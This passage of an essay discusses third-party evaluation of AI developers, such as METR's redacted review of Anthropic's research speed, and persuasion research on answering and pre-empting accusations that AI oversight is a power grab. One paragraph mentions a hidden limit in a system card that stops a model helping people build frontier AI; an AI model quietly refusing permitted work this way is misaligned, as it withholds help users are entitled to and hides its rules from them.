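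Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because if the danger is that AI is improving too fast, publishing a guide to improving it faster would add to that danger. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so an outsider can't tell how much of the secrecy is for safety. The redactions don't seem to have hidden bad news, since METR remained free to publish a conclusion less comfortable than Anthropic's own and to say where redactions mattered. The public therefore has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is a real improvement for someone who distrusts AI companies, though they still have to take METR's word without proof.

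Anthropic's power to choose the questions may be a more serious problem than its power over the evidence. Midway through the review, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had reached no conclusion by then, so the result would not necessarily have been embarrassing. But critics who think the company's talk of safety is cover for a race would want that figure more than almost any other.

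The terms also varied from one METR project to the next.

| METR's work in 2026 | Who controlled the published text | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February–March | METR, after the companies had removed non-public details | A company could withdraw without the public finding out |
| Evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, September | Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text | Access to the model for testing lasted ten working days |
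| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, August–October | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |

METR (2026) disclosed Anthropic's right to edit at the top of its summary of the Opus evaluation. It was just as frank in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". METR relies on good relationships with companies, and had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It has also said elsewhere that it never meant to claim it was auditing anyone, so a politician who calls its reports audits promises the public more than METR does.

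The Gujarat reform ended auditors' financial dependence on factories. METR depends on AI companies for access, and it noted that criticising redactions could affect its access in future. A legal right to enter, like the one the July FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers at the largest developers, would address this dependence better than unpaid work.

Secret evidence is also a bigger problem in AI than in accounting. A financial auditor checks a company's books against rules that everybody can read. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that the science of losing control of AI is still too young to have such standards. Researchers therefore have to debate what a company's evidence means, and outsiders can't take part without seeing it. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views.

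Somebody other than Anthropic, which benefits from the secrecy, could decide which evidence the public sees and which stays secret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report but wants Congress to demand the full version. A judge could also read disputed passages in private and rule on whether to release them, as American judges can when a government agency refuses to release a document.

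### Answering the accusation

People may not notice that a rule is well designed, so its defenders still have to reply when someone calls it a power grab. If the charge is false, they can rebut it. In six experiments by Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch (2019), 1,773 people encountered someone who argued misleadingly against vaccination or climate science. Replies reduced the influence of these arguments whether they corrected the facts or exposed the misleading technique, and doing both worked no better than doing one.

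Correcting a fact may not change the opinion that goes with it. In 2016, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed Americans a correction of Donald Trump's claims about rising crime. People's beliefs about crime became more accurate, but their opinions of Trump hardly changed. Similarly, someone who learns that a bill creates no licence may still dislike it because she dislikes the officials who will administer it.

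When a charge is partly true, defenders should concede the true part and explain what they have done about it. Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis found that messages that raised an objection and answered it were more persuasive than messages that ignored it. Outside advertising, raising an objection without answering it was less persuasive than not mentioning it. A supporter of audits could admit, for example, that fixed costs fall harder on smaller companies, then point to the spending threshold.

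This kind of honesty can reduce support. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) gave more than 13,000 Danes and Americans different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Openness about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing to take the vaccine. An AI regulator that admits its reviews delay useful models may lose some support at first, but more people might believe it the next time it calls a model dangerous.

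Disclosing sponsors helps the audience judge both sides. Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler (2015) found that attack ads from unknown groups were more effective than attack ads from candidates, and that revealing the groups' donors removed the advantage. Supporters of AI oversight who take Anthropic's money would probably also lose some persuasiveness by disclosing it, but they would lose more if an opponent revealed it instead.

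### Warning people in advance

Defenders can also answer the accusation before people hear it. In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire proposed that exposure to a weakened form of an argument could help people resist persuasion, much as exposure to a weakened virus builds immunity. An inoculation message warns people that someone may try to mislead them, shows them a small example and explains what is wrong with it.

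John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker published an experiment in 2017 with about 400 Americans, some of whom read about a petition in which thousands of people with science degrees rejected human-caused global warming. Few of the signatories were climate scientists. The petition pushed people with different political outlooks further apart, mainly by lowering acceptance of the science among strong supporters of free markets. It did not have this effect on participants who had first read about "fake experts", with an old cigarette advertisement that cited doctors as the example.

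Later research has mostly supported inoculation. Chang Lu and colleagues (2023) pooled 42 studies with 42,530 participants and found that inoculation made misinformation seem less credible by 0.36 standard deviations. That would make the average inoculated person more sceptical than about 64% of the comparison group. The effects wear off, however. When Thomas Zerback and colleagues warned people about fake grassroots comments online, the protection disappeared within two weeks.

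Researchers disagree about whether inoculation makes people more discerning or just more suspicious. Suppose someone hears ten true accusations and ten false ones, and believes eight of the true and five of the false. If a warning leaves her believing only three of the false ones but still eight of the true, she has become better at telling them apart. If she also believes only six of the true ones, she has just become harder to convince. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments on inoculation games in 2023 and found that the games mostly made people more suspicious. Almog Simchon and colleagues (2025) pooled 33 experiments with about 37,000 people and found that inoculation made people more discerning, with no general increase in suspicion. The larger analysis deserves more weight, but several of its co-authors helped develop the method it tests.

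Some of the accusations in the anti-control frame are true, so it matters that resistance to persuasion can also serve bad causes. In 1995 Michael Burgoon, Michael Pfau and Thomas Birk concluded that the oil company Mobil's opinion-style advertisements could inoculate readers, protecting their attitudes from later criticism.

Suppose Anthropic had warned its customers in May 2026 that critics would soon accuse it of using safety to hold back rivals, and had called the accusation a standard smear. In June, readers of the Fable system card found a hidden limit on helping people build frontier AI. Customers who had believed the warning would have been more likely to dismiss an accurate report of the limit. The warning would have been manipulative in a sense the philosopher Robert Noggle has described, because it would have worked by leading people into a mistake. This would be true even if the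 limit was justified, since the customers would have lost the chance to judge it.

Inoculating the public against the truth could also backfire. John Banas and Gregory Miller (2013) inoculated students against a film promoting conspiracy theories about the September 11 attacks, and the treatment worked. It worked less well on students they had first warned that inoculation messages were themselves an attempt at influence. If people caught a company or regulator doing this, they would have received much the same warning, and might then doubt its honest warnings too.

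An honest campaign would therefore warn people about a misleading technique without saying whether the accusation is true. It could explain that a danger can be real even if someone profits from warning about it, and give an example of a company on each side of the argument. It would also have to say that a profit motive is a good reason to check the warning, and disclose who drafted the bill, who paid for the campaign and which companies the rules cover. Some people will decide from this information that the critics are right.
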